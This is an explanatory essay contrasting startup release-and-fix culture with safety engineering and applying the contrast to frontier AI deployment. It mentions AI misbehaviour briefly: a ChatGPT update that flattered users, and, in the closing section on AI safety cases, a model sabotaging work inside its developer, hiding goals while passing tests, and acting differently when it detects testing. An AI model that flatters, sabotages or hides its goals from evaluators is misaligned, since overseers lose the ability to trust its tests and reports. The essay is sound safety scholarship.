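# Startup iteration culture and safety-engineering caution in AI development

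## Two ways of learning whether something is safe

Startup founders and safety engineers have different ways of finding out how something new can fail. Founders who follow the lean startup, a method of building companies by testing cheap early versions of a product on real customers, release early and fix faults as people run into them. The method developed in web software, where faults are usually cheap to fix. Safety engineering developed in response to accidents that killed people. Safety engineers work on things like aircraft, medicines and oil platforms, and they gather evidence that a system is acceptably safe before anyone depends on it.

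Several companies that build advanced AI release their models in steps, a practice they call iterative deployment and describe as a safety policy. It resembles the way startups develop products, but its stated aim is that of safety engineering. Whether the two methods are compatible depends on what each assumes about failure, and those assumptions come from the settings where the methods developed.

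### Origins of the lean startup

For decades, founders of technology companies began by writing a business plan with a five-year forecast. They used it to raise money, then built the product for months or years with little input from customers. Often they learned that nobody wanted most of the features only when the sales staff tried to sell it. Steve Blank, who had worked in eight high-tech startups before he turned to teaching, thought founders who worked this way misunderstood what a startup is. In *Why the Lean Start-Up Changes Everything*, Blank (2013) wrote that an established company carries out a business model, while a startup is still searching for one.

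His alternative was customer development. Founders treat every part of the plan (price, features, how they will sell) as a guess, and ask possible buyers about each guess before committing money to it. Blank was teaching this at Berkeley by 2003. In one of his later examples, two Stanford students wanted to build robotic mowers for places like golf courses. They talked to more than 100 customers in ten weeks and found that golf courses did not much want the machine, but farmers badly wanted a way to kill weeds without chemicals. The students changed course after losing only part of one term, and had a prototype within another ten weeks.

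In 2004 Blank invested in IMVU, which made a chat service with three-dimensional avatars, on condition that its founders, Eric Ries and Will Harvey, take his course. Ries combined customer development with agile development, in which programmers build software in short repeated cycles, and noticed how much both resembled Toyota's lean manufacturing. He first published the name "lean startup" in September 2008 on his blog, Startup Lessons Learned, in a series of posts that began with *What does a startup CTO actually do?* (2008). "Lean" referred both to lean manufacturing and to spending little, which free software had made much easier. The financial crisis broke the same month. Ries later told the journalist Wade Roush that "the timing could not have been better", though he put it down to luck (Roush, *Eric Ries and the Origins of the Lean Startup Theory*, 2011). His book *The Lean Startup*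 followed in 2011.

The method's best-known tool is the minimum viable product. In *What is an MVP?*, Ries defines it as the version of a new product that lets a team collect "the maximum amount of validated learning about customers with the least effort". Validated learning means conclusions that the team has checked against what customers actually do. Ries warns that finding the right minimum takes judgement. IMVU released its first version after six months, whereas an earlier company of his had taken nearly five years to launch. His team once spent two weeks on a feature that nobody wanted, and he thought even that was far too long, because a small advertisement would have shown the lack of interest.

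By 2006, Paul Graham, whose firm Y Combinator funds young companies, was repeatedly advising founders to release a first version quickly and improve it as users react (Graham, 2006, *The Hardest Lessons for Startups to Learn*). He wanted that version to be small but not full of bugs, which users hate. He had seen many startups die because they released too slowly and none because they released too quickly. This is an investor's observation about why companies die, and it doesn't cover how their users fared. LinkedIn's founder, Reid Hoffman, said more bluntly that if your first release doesn't embarrass you, "you released it too late" (quoted in Business Insider, *LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman shares 3 lessons he learned*). Some founders took this as permission to be reckless. According to WinBuzzer, Hoffman later objected that he had written "embarrassed", not "indicted".

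Facebook turned the attitude into a slogan, "Move fast and break things". Its founder explained it to future investors in the *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO* (2012), part of the company's filing to go public, writing that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Ries reprinted the passage the same day in Startup Lessons Learned's *The Hacker Way* (2012) and welcomed it as a 21st-century manifesto.

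Two years later, at Facebook's developer conference on 30 April 2014, Zuckerberg replaced the slogan with "Move fast with stable infrastructure". He promised outside programmers that the company would keep its core interfaces stable for two years and fix major bugs within 48 hours, The Next Web (2014) reported. In remarks carried by India TV, he said that fixing bugs "was slowing us down". He also wanted other companies to rely on Facebook as "critical infrastructure" for their own apps, according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Facebook Doesn't 'Move Fast And Break Things' Anymore*. These reasons had little to do with harm. Facebook became more careful once others had begun to build on it.

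Facebook's engineers had never treated all breakage alike. Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, recalls in *Stable Infra* that the team building the Messenger app in 2011 put up with crashes, which it could fix, but stopped all other work if a message silently failed to arrive. In *Safer, Not Later* (2023), a programmer who writes as Glyph argues that the slogan "move fast and break things" had an unspoken first half, which was to do the work that makes broken things safe enough. On this account, the trouble began when people applied the slogan outside software engineering without its first half.

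### Origins of safety engineering

Much of safety engineering consists of rules that governments wrote after a disaster. In 1938, the year after a poisonous elixir killed more than a hundred people, the United States began requiring drug makers to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. A collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956 helped persuade Congress to create a federal agency for air safety. Britain adopted its present rules for offshore oil after the destruction of Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea.

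On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform removed a pressure safety valve from a pump to check it and covered the gap with a metal disc. Everyone should have learned of such work through the platform's written permit system. *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a CCPS bulletin for chemical engineers, reports that the two crews discussed the pump at the shift change but not the valve, and that nobody had recorded the valve's removal in the control room or maintenance logs. The new shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas leaked from where the disc was fitted and caught fire, according to The Press and Journal's summary of the public inquiry's findings.

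The first explosion set off a series of fires that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform. The disaster killed 167 people, and 61 of those on board survived. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* notes that the inquiry, under the judge Lord Cullen, sat for 180 days. Cullen thought that fewer men might have died in the living quarters if someone had told them to get out by whatever means they could.

Occidental's permit system had already broken down in an earlier accident, after which the courts fined the company. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, acknowledged this in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1990). An opposition speaker added that the earlier accident had killed a worker in 1987 and that Occidental had not changed its arrangements afterwards. Occidental had therefore not learned from a smaller failure. Government inspectors had also visited the platform regularly and found faults. Cullen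 concluded that senior managers were too easily satisfied that the platform was safe.

He made 106 recommendations. The main one was that every operator should prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its installation is safe enough. Under this recommendation, no new installation would start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. He also wanted operators to audit themselves regularly, because Occidental's procedures had worked less well in practice than on paper. Parliament's rules took effect in 1993, and from the end of November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case.

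The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), estimated in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) that the regulations cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995. Many managers complained about paperwork. HSE also reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, but it was judging its own rules and drew its risk figures from a limited number of safety cases. Some managers credited the shock of the disaster more than the regulations.

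### Where the two traditions disagree

Both traditions learn from failure in similar ways. At IMVU, Ries used a technique called Five Whys. If an engineer's code broke the site, the team asked why the automatic checks had missed it, why the engineer had not seen the problem, why nobody had trained the engineer properly, and so on, and fixed something at every level. Cullen's inquiry moved from a missing valve to a poor handover, then to the permit system and the managers above it.

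The disagreement is about what to do before anything breaks. "Instead of deciding upfront what might go wrong", Ries wrote of IMVU, "we use what actually went wrong". The rules that followed Piper Alpha legally require operators to identify possible failures in advance.

Founders and safety engineers differ over who should encounter a failure, when, and at what scale. In a lean startup, customers encounter failures after release, and the company tries to keep each one small, often by showing a change to only a few users at first. The founder accepts a steady run of such failures because each does little damage and the company can undo it. In safety engineering, the engineers should encounter failures before use, in analysis, on a test rig, or in a trial with volunteers who know the risk. They expect that at least one possible failure will be neither small nor reversible, and want to find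 it while it is still hypothetical.

The word "failure" also covers different things in the two traditions. Lean startup teachers usually mean that nobody wants the product. The two students with the mower found out that golf courses would not buy it. They were not trying to find out whether it could injure anyone, and ten weeks of customer interviews would have told them little about that. Ries did address the objection that some software is too important to release continuously. In another post on Startup Lessons Learned, he replied that "mission critical is in the eye of the beholder" and gave the example of a new IMVU release that had ruined a sixteen-year-old's birthday party. He granted that the US Army, which cannot have products fail in the field, tests them exhaustively before use. The major certifications took about two years, and he thought that delay would kill most startups.

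Founders nonetheless have a strong argument against relying on tests alone. Ries pointed out that a bug that appears once in a million uses will never show up in a laboratory, but will appear several times a day in a product with millions of customers. Glyph adds that some faults come to light only when users meet them, and that delaying a release does not uncover them. A safety engineer can accept all of this and still answer that it holds only where users can survive the discovery, since Piper Alpha's faults also came to light in use.

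Safety engineering has a weakness too, because its analyses describe a system as the designers imagine it. Occidental had a permit system before the disaster, but its workers did not follow it consistently. A safety case could fail in the same way if nobody checked it against daily practice, and Cullen insisted on audits to prevent that.

### Why the dispute matters for AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build them, known in the field as labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab trains a model on very large amounts of text and other data instead of programming its abilities line by line, so it has to test the model to find out what it can do. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, so nobody can list all its uses in advance.

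Frontier models fall between a web service and an oil platform. A lab can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers nearly as quickly as Facebook can change a page, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the files for anyone to download. In either case, it cannot undo what people have already done with the model's help. The argument from rare bugs applies fully, since millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. The argument from Piper Alpha also applies if any of those things could be catastrophic.

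Some critics think the trouble starts earlier, in how software companies organise their work. Kelts and Sharma (2023), in *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety*, argue that agile development fits badly with the checks that governments were then proposing for AI. Assessing a product's impact requires knowing its final use, which agile teams leave open, and auditing it requires records, which they tend not to keep. What one developer knows may never reach the next, just as on Piper Alpha one shift knew something that the next did not. Kelts and Sharma would keep agile methods, which they think suit regular risk checks and outside feedback, but would bring back some of the documentation and accept some of the delay. Their argument is about software practice in general, and they do not examine how any one lab develops its models.

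Competition also pushes labs to release. Google held back its chatbot Bard for years, then released it within months of OpenAI's ChatGPT. A lab in that position may sincerely believe that it will learn something from a release, but it would have reason to release even without that belief.

Whether release is a good way to learn if a model is safe should depend on how bad the worst failure could be and whether anyone could reverse it. Economists have tried to work out how much a cautious society should give up to learn in this way. It is unclear whether the labs took their policy of releasing models step by step from startup culture, or came to it through worries about safety or the need for revenue. Among the labs' critics, many AI safety organisations are themselves young and short of time, and some have adopted startup methods. It is also unclear whether they have adopted startups' assumptions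 about failure along with their speed.

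## How the startup release loop works

The lean startup follows a cycle that Ries named the build-measure-learn loop. A team releases something small, measures how people use it, and decides from the results what to build next. Companies that run websites now put many of their software changes through a similar loop, sometimes dozens of times a day. They have added checks that limit the damage from faulty changes.

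### One change, step by step

Small releases make failures easier to trace. If an engineer at an online shop changes only the code that calculates delivery charges and orders start to fail, the team knows where to look. Glyph uses this point to argue against delaying releases. Engineers keep writing code while a company waits, so the eventual release bundles together many changes, any of which might have caused a failure. Price, in *Safe at Any Speed*, points out that a small change is also easier to review and undo. His main example is Monzo, a regulated British bank whose engineers release more than 100 times a day. Incidents there fell while the engineering team grew from about 50 people to more than 250.

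A colleague reads the new code, and automated tests check that a set of sample orders still produces the right totals. These tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who keep large services running, warns that test conditions never quite match real ones and that some defects will reach users.

The shop therefore uses a staged rollout, releasing a change first to a small group of users, called the canary, and widening access if nothing goes wrong. Here the canary is 1% of customers, or 10,000 people. The other 990,000 stay on the old version and serve as a control group.

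Suppose a company handles 1 million orders a day, one per customer, and first releases a new version to 10,000 customers as a test, called a canary. The old version fails on 0.1% of orders for reasons unrelated to the change, but the new version has a fault and fails on 2%. In the canary, 200 orders fail where the team would expect 10, and the monitoring software raises an alarm. If the engineer had released the change to everyone, 20,000 orders would have failed in a day.

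The team has to count the two groups separately, because the failure rate across the whole shop has risen only from 0.1% to about 0.12%, which nobody would notice. Google gives a similar example, in which a version that gets 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests raises the overall error rate to 1%. Google also advises against comparing the same service before and after a change, because customers behave differently on a Monday than at a weekend.

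Once the alarm sounds, the shop rolls back the release, returning the canary customers to the earlier version. If the figures had looked normal, the team would have widened the release in stages until everyone had it. Early stages rely on obvious signals such as crashes and failed requests, while later stages have enough users to reveal subtler problems. A team needs to prepare the rollback before the release begins, and Google Cloud notes that rolling back can be awkward when another service already depends on the new version.

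Teams running this loop expect some failures. Google's engineers set a reliability target below 100% and treat the permitted shortfall as an "error budget" that new releases may use up.

### What a small trial can miss

The shop caught the fault because it was common. The same trial can miss a rare fault, and a short calculation shows how rare a fault must be to go unnoticed.

Let p be the chance that any one customer hits a certain fault, and suppose that customers hit it independently of each other. The chance that n customers all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean trial leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

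(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

For the shop's 10,000 canary customers, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about one customer in 3,300. A fault that hits one customer in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of affecting none of them (0.99999 to the power of 10,000). The trial will probably look clean, the shop will release the change to everyone, and about ten of its million customers will hit the fault. The shop would need about 300,000 customers in the trial to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

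Real trials do worse than this because the rule assumes somebody recognises the failure when it happens. About ten canary orders fail on an ordinary day, so an eleventh would not stand out.

The rule also assumes that the trial resembles later use. Glyph describes a shop with a bug that appears only when more than 10,000 people use the site at once. The bug would stay hidden through any number of quiet days until the busiest day of the year.

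How much this matters depends on what happens to the ten customers. If they pay the wrong delivery charge, the shop can refund them. If the shop sells food and the fault removes an allergy warning, some of them could end up in hospital.

### Evidence that speed and reliability can go together

For more than a decade, DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed people who work in software about how often their team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly the team recovers from a bad release, and what share of releases need urgent repair. According to Price, the best teams in the 2019 survey released 208 times as often as the worst, and the share of their releases that needed urgent repair was one-seventh as large.

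Those two figures also imply that the best teams had about 30 times as many failed releases (208 divided by 7). That is an improvement only if each failure does much less damage. Small changes and quick recovery make this likely for a website, but the failure rate doesn't measure harm.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. It sorts teams into seven types, and the two that combine above-average speed with stable releases make up about 40% of respondents. Another 15% are in a type that is stable but slow. So a team can be both fast and reliable, but the survey doesn't show that speeding up would make a slow team more reliable.

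The method has other weaknesses. DORA recruits much of its sample through blog posts, email and social media, and adds a paid panel. Respondents describe their own teams. Price concedes that people who answer such surveys probably care more than most about modern release methods, but thinks that ten years of consistent results are hard to dismiss. However, the same kind of volunteer could produce the same bias every year. The results have not been perfectly consistent either, since medium performers reported a lower failure rate than high performers in 2024.

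AI coding tools have strained the loop further by increasing the number of changes that pass through it. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, those who used AI more reported higher throughput but still more instability. DORA changed how it measured AI adoption that year and described its results as comparisons because it could not be sure that AI was the cause.

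DORA tested some engineers' claim that instability matters less if a team can fix things faster, and found no evidence for it. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout, however much AI people used. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved first, because under pressure to move faster "stability kind of comes second".

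More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell tools for tracking engineers' work. Faros reported in 2026, from the records of 22,000 developers, that incidents per code change had more than tripled. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* found that the industries with the slowest output, including finance, reported the highest software quality. Both firms could gain from alarming managers, but their figures are at least evidence against the idea that speed alone brings reliability. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

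In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version of its Firefox web browser every six weeks. Earlier versions had come out much further apart. Mozilla argued that "small, frequent releases improve quality, too". *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, compared the two periods by crash rate, running time before a crash, and bugs found after release. Users did not encounter significantly more bugs under the faster schedule, and developers fixed them sooner, but the browser tended to crash earlier in use.

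Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) compared 72,114 Firefox issue reports in *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on Integration Delay* to study how long finished fixes waited to be released. According to the summary in *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021), developers fixed issues faster after Firefox switched to rapid releases, but the fixes took longer to reach users. Developers had tended to clear the backlog in the slower releases, but favoured issues from the current cycle in the faster ones.

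Firefox sped up its releases without becoming clearly less reliable. This is a weaker result than DORA's, but the data behind it are stronger. Both results concern software whose usual failure is a crash or a faulty feature, so they provide little evidence about a single release that does great damage.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. To keep up with attackers, the company sends its customers frequent updates to the rules the software uses to spot suspicious activity. These updates don't change the program itself, and CrowdStrike released them faster than new versions of the program.

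In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but its program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because in every test the 21st field held a wildcard, a setting that accepts anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The first several rules the company sent to customers used the same setting and worked.

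On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed the 21st value from a list that didn't have one. CrowdStrike's program tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The outage affected millions of devices (The Hacker News, 2024) and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. About 99% of the affected software was back online ten days later.

According to a company statement in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike had justified the release partly by its trust in an automatic checker, which had a bug, and partly by the success of earlier releases. None of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it.

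CrowdStrike did not use staged rollouts for these rules. A staged rollout would almost certainly have caught the fault, since an affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent the program the relevant kind of notification. Releasing the rules to 1% of computers first would have turned millions of crashes into tens of thousands. CrowdStrike has since added staged rollouts for its rules and now lets customers choose when and where to receive them.

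### Conditions for safe iteration

The shop's loop worked because of the kind of fault it met. Each step in the loop depends on something about the fault, and together these give five conditions:

- Failures are visible. The monitoring software has to pick up the failure, or the release will widen as if nothing had happened. A missing allergy warning would not change the number of failed orders. A fault can even improve the figures a team watches, as when users liked a 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered them.
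- Failures are small. The harm to the canary group has to be tolerable, which depends on how badly each person fares as well as how many people there are.
- Failures appear quickly. A canary may last minutes or days. If the harm takes a year to emerge, everyone will have the new version by then.
- Failures are reversible. A rollback restores the old software but not what the new version has already done. Google's own calculation of what a canary can cost leaves out incidents such as data leaks, and after some failures there may be nobody left to perform a rollback.
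- The people who bear the failures accepted the risk. The loop runs just as smoothly without their consent, so a company has to add this condition deliberately.

The last condition is the easiest to mistake for ordinary good practice. Schaevitz (2017), in a conference talk on rollouts, lists the people who might use a new version, starting with the developers' own testers, followed by trusted outsiders, free users and paying customers. Releasing to them in that order would first expose the people who know most about the risk. But the slides mostly list costs to the company, such as lost revenue and broken contracts. Free users come before paying ones, though they have not agreed to any more risk. The list leaves out people who don't use the product but whom it might harm.

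Whether these conditions hold depends on the fault, so the same company can meet them with one change and fail them with another. The conditions also depend on each other. If a fault is too rare to show up in the canary, the staged rollout gives almost no protection against it, and the company has to rely on the harm being mild or reversible when the fault reaches everyone.

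## How safety engineers build confidence before use

Some faults are too rare to show up in a small trial but cause harm that can't be undone, so a company has to find them before people use its product. Safety engineers work out what could go wrong, reduce the danger, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The result is pre-deployment assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose.

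### From a hazard to a safety case

Suppose the online shop sells food and wants a program that replaces out-of-stock items with similar ones. The engineers begin by listing hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm. For example, the program might send a customer with a nut allergy a substitute that contains nuts.

Next they estimate severity and likelihood. The worst outcome is a death. For the likelihood, suppose that 1% of the shop's million daily orders come from customers who have registered a serious allergy, that the program changes 5% of orders, and that 2% of substitutes contain the customer's allergen. That makes 10 dangerous deliveries a day (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02), or 3,650 a year. Most customers would read the label, but someone could miss it. A staged rollout to 1% of customers would produce one such delivery every ten days, and the monitoring software would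 record it as a successful order.

Then the engineers add safeguards, and the best one is usually to remove the hazard. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank backup parts and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. The shop could make no substitutions for customers with a registered allergy. That would be simpler than checking the ingredients of every substitute, and ingredient lists contain mistakes.

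The engineers set out their reasoning in a safety case, as Cullen wanted oil platform operators to do. The main claim is usually too broad to prove directly, so the engineers divide it into smaller ones. Here the main claim is that no customer with a registered allergy receives a substitute.

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The program knows who has registered an allergy | It checks the register before each substitution and makes none if it cannot read the register | Engineers disconnect the register in a test, and substitutions stop |
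| No other software can change the order | Only one part of the software can alter an order after payment | Two engineers who did not write the code search it for other routes |
| Warehouse staff do not substitute by hand | The packing scanner rejects any item that is not on the order | Inspectors open 5,000 packed orders and find no substitutes |

Finding no failures in 5,000 inspected orders is weaker evidence than it looks, because by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000. That would mean about six failures a day among the 10,000 orders that customers with allergies place. The engineers can expect a lower rate only because they know how the scanner works.

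An independent reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument. A good reviewer might ask who eats the food instead of examining the software. A customer may be ordering for a child or a guest whose allergy is not on the register, so the main claim could be true and somebody could still die. The shop might respond by printing a warning on every substitute, and would then have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The UK Ministry of Defence (2024), in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, expects its projects to show that each risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. It also wants them to start the safety case at the concept stage, and to update it before user trials and again before the system enters service.

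### Why testing cannot show that a failure is extremely rare

Makers of flight-control software cannot get enough evidence by running more tests, because the failure rates they need are far too low. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but engineers would need to see several failures to estimate the rate well.

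Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined what happens if programmers fix each bug as it appears and keep testing. In one experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs turn up first, and each remaining one takes longer to find. A startup that releases and fixes quickly will therefore see rapid improvement at first, but cannot reach this level of reliability this way.

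Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the research organisation RAND, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

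A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles without a death needed to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If the cars did cause deaths, estimating the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Less severe failures are more common and so easier to measure, and a few million miles could be enough to compare crashes and injuries.

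The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. The software researcher Lorenzo Strigini states this assumption in a defence of the calculation quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strictly, a company that updates its cars' software every month would have to restart the count after each update. Researchers at the self-driving company Waymo therefore treat crash rates as one input to a safety case, as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*.

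RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) also gives founders some support, pointing out that nobody may be able to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are on the road. Until then, confidence has to come from understanding the design, and testing can only show that this understanding is wrong.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks many safety engineers look for the wrong kinds of causes when they analyze accidents. Most of their tools are 50 to 70 years old and treat an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that in modern systems, people may die even when every part works as its designers intended. Software does not wear out, and it usually causes harm by doing exactly what its developers meant it to do in a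 situation they had not considered.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In a chemical plant, for example, a controller, which may be a person or a program, adjusts valves to keep the pressure in a reactor below a limit. It acts on a model of the reactor's state, which it updates from sensor readings. If the model is wrong, the controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still cause an explosion. The new shift on Piper Alpha had a wrong model when they started the pump. Engineers using Leveson's method ask when each action would be dangerous and what could lead the controller to take it at that point. They also apply this method to managers, who act on reports that may be incomplete.

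Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the argument to AI. A model is one component of a system, so high scores on tests of its accuracy, bias or safety do not establish that the whole system is safe. One of their examples is a program that helped allocate care to high-risk patients and used the cost of each patient's past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this although they had been worried about bias. Kroll and colleagues reject discussion of catastrophe from hypothetical future AI, so their argument is about systems already in use.

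Sociologists have disagreed about whether good organisation can prevent accidents in complex systems. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways that nobody can foresee and trouble spreads faster than anyone can respond. He concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. Other researchers pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are dangerous but rarely have disasters, and called them high-reliability organisations.

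PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a guide for hospitals, lists five habits of high-reliability organisations. Their staff expect failure and treat near misses as warnings, distrust simple explanations, keep track of what is happening on the front line, defer to whoever knows most regardless of rank, and practise recovering from emergencies. Few studies have measured whether hospitals that adopt these habits become safer.

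Dulac and colleagues doubt that the habits explain the safety records. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sections and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. People in these organisations also know almost everything about their technology, whereas NASA flew the Space Shuttle with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems in its critical parts. But they also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because shipbuilders, for example, can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink.

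Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Labs can adopt the habits of such organisations, but they lack the near-complete technical knowledge that the original ones had.

### The Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry into the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

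BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod safety case, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and gave the Ministry of Defence the impression that it had finished. A team at the ministry then classified the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. In the summary of his review, Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

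Even before the fire, the Nimrod's 30-year record was weak evidence of safety. It could show that such accidents were uncommon, but not that they were rare enough, and both the aircraft and its use had changed. BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF had flown the Nimrods much harder since the late 1990s.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod had helped to write its safety case, and that few of them knew it existed. He wanted the organisation to write shorter documents itself, with help from its front-line staff, and to call them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. He still considered safety cases invaluable if used properly.

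Leveson considers the Nimrod typical. If engineers assess safety after finishing the design, changes are so expensive that everyone involved hopes to find nothing serious. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs, among her main objections to safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, accept that this objection is credible but reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. The Nimrod is an extreme example of late assessment, since the aircraft entered service in 1969 and work on its safety case began in 2001.

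In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had new software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The sensor readings were false, and the software responded as designed. Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this software. Boeing told regulators that the software's successful use in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the tanker's version compared two sensors while the airliner's relied on one, and Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences.

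CrowdStrike made a similar mistake about its earlier releases. The Ministry of Defence says contractors who rely on past experience should show that it applies to the updated system. The 737 MAX also lacked a fully independent check, because the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

### Safety cases for AI models

Around 2024, researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier models. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to make the case that their systems are safe. They would also provide evidence about their safety culture, as nuclear operators do, and a plan for emergencies, since dangers might appear suddenly.

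In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. In future, a developer might also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues developed the first kind into a template for cyberattack risks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and argues that a model that fails the tasks could not provide much help. This works only if the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed, and the developer can no longer use the argument once a model passes.

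Later work has tried to make the method more rigorous. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for problems that older safety cases handled poorly, such as judging a model's answers when nobody knows the right ones, or keeping the case valid after the developer updates the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies lessons from older industries to one of the hardest cases, where a model behaves well during tests while hiding other goals. In 2025 Anthropic published something close to a complete safety case on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work inside the company. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and the evaluation organisation METR reviewed its argument.

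The most serious objection to all of these is that no accepted theory predicts how a neural network, the kind of program behind these models, will behave. An engineer who has tested a steel beam under several loads can use the theory of materials to predict what it will do under others. A developer can read every number inside a model and still be unable to predict its answer to a question nobody has tried. The evidence therefore consists mostly of test results, which have the limits that Butler and Finelli described. Testers also learn little from ordinary use about people trying to defeat the safeguards, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

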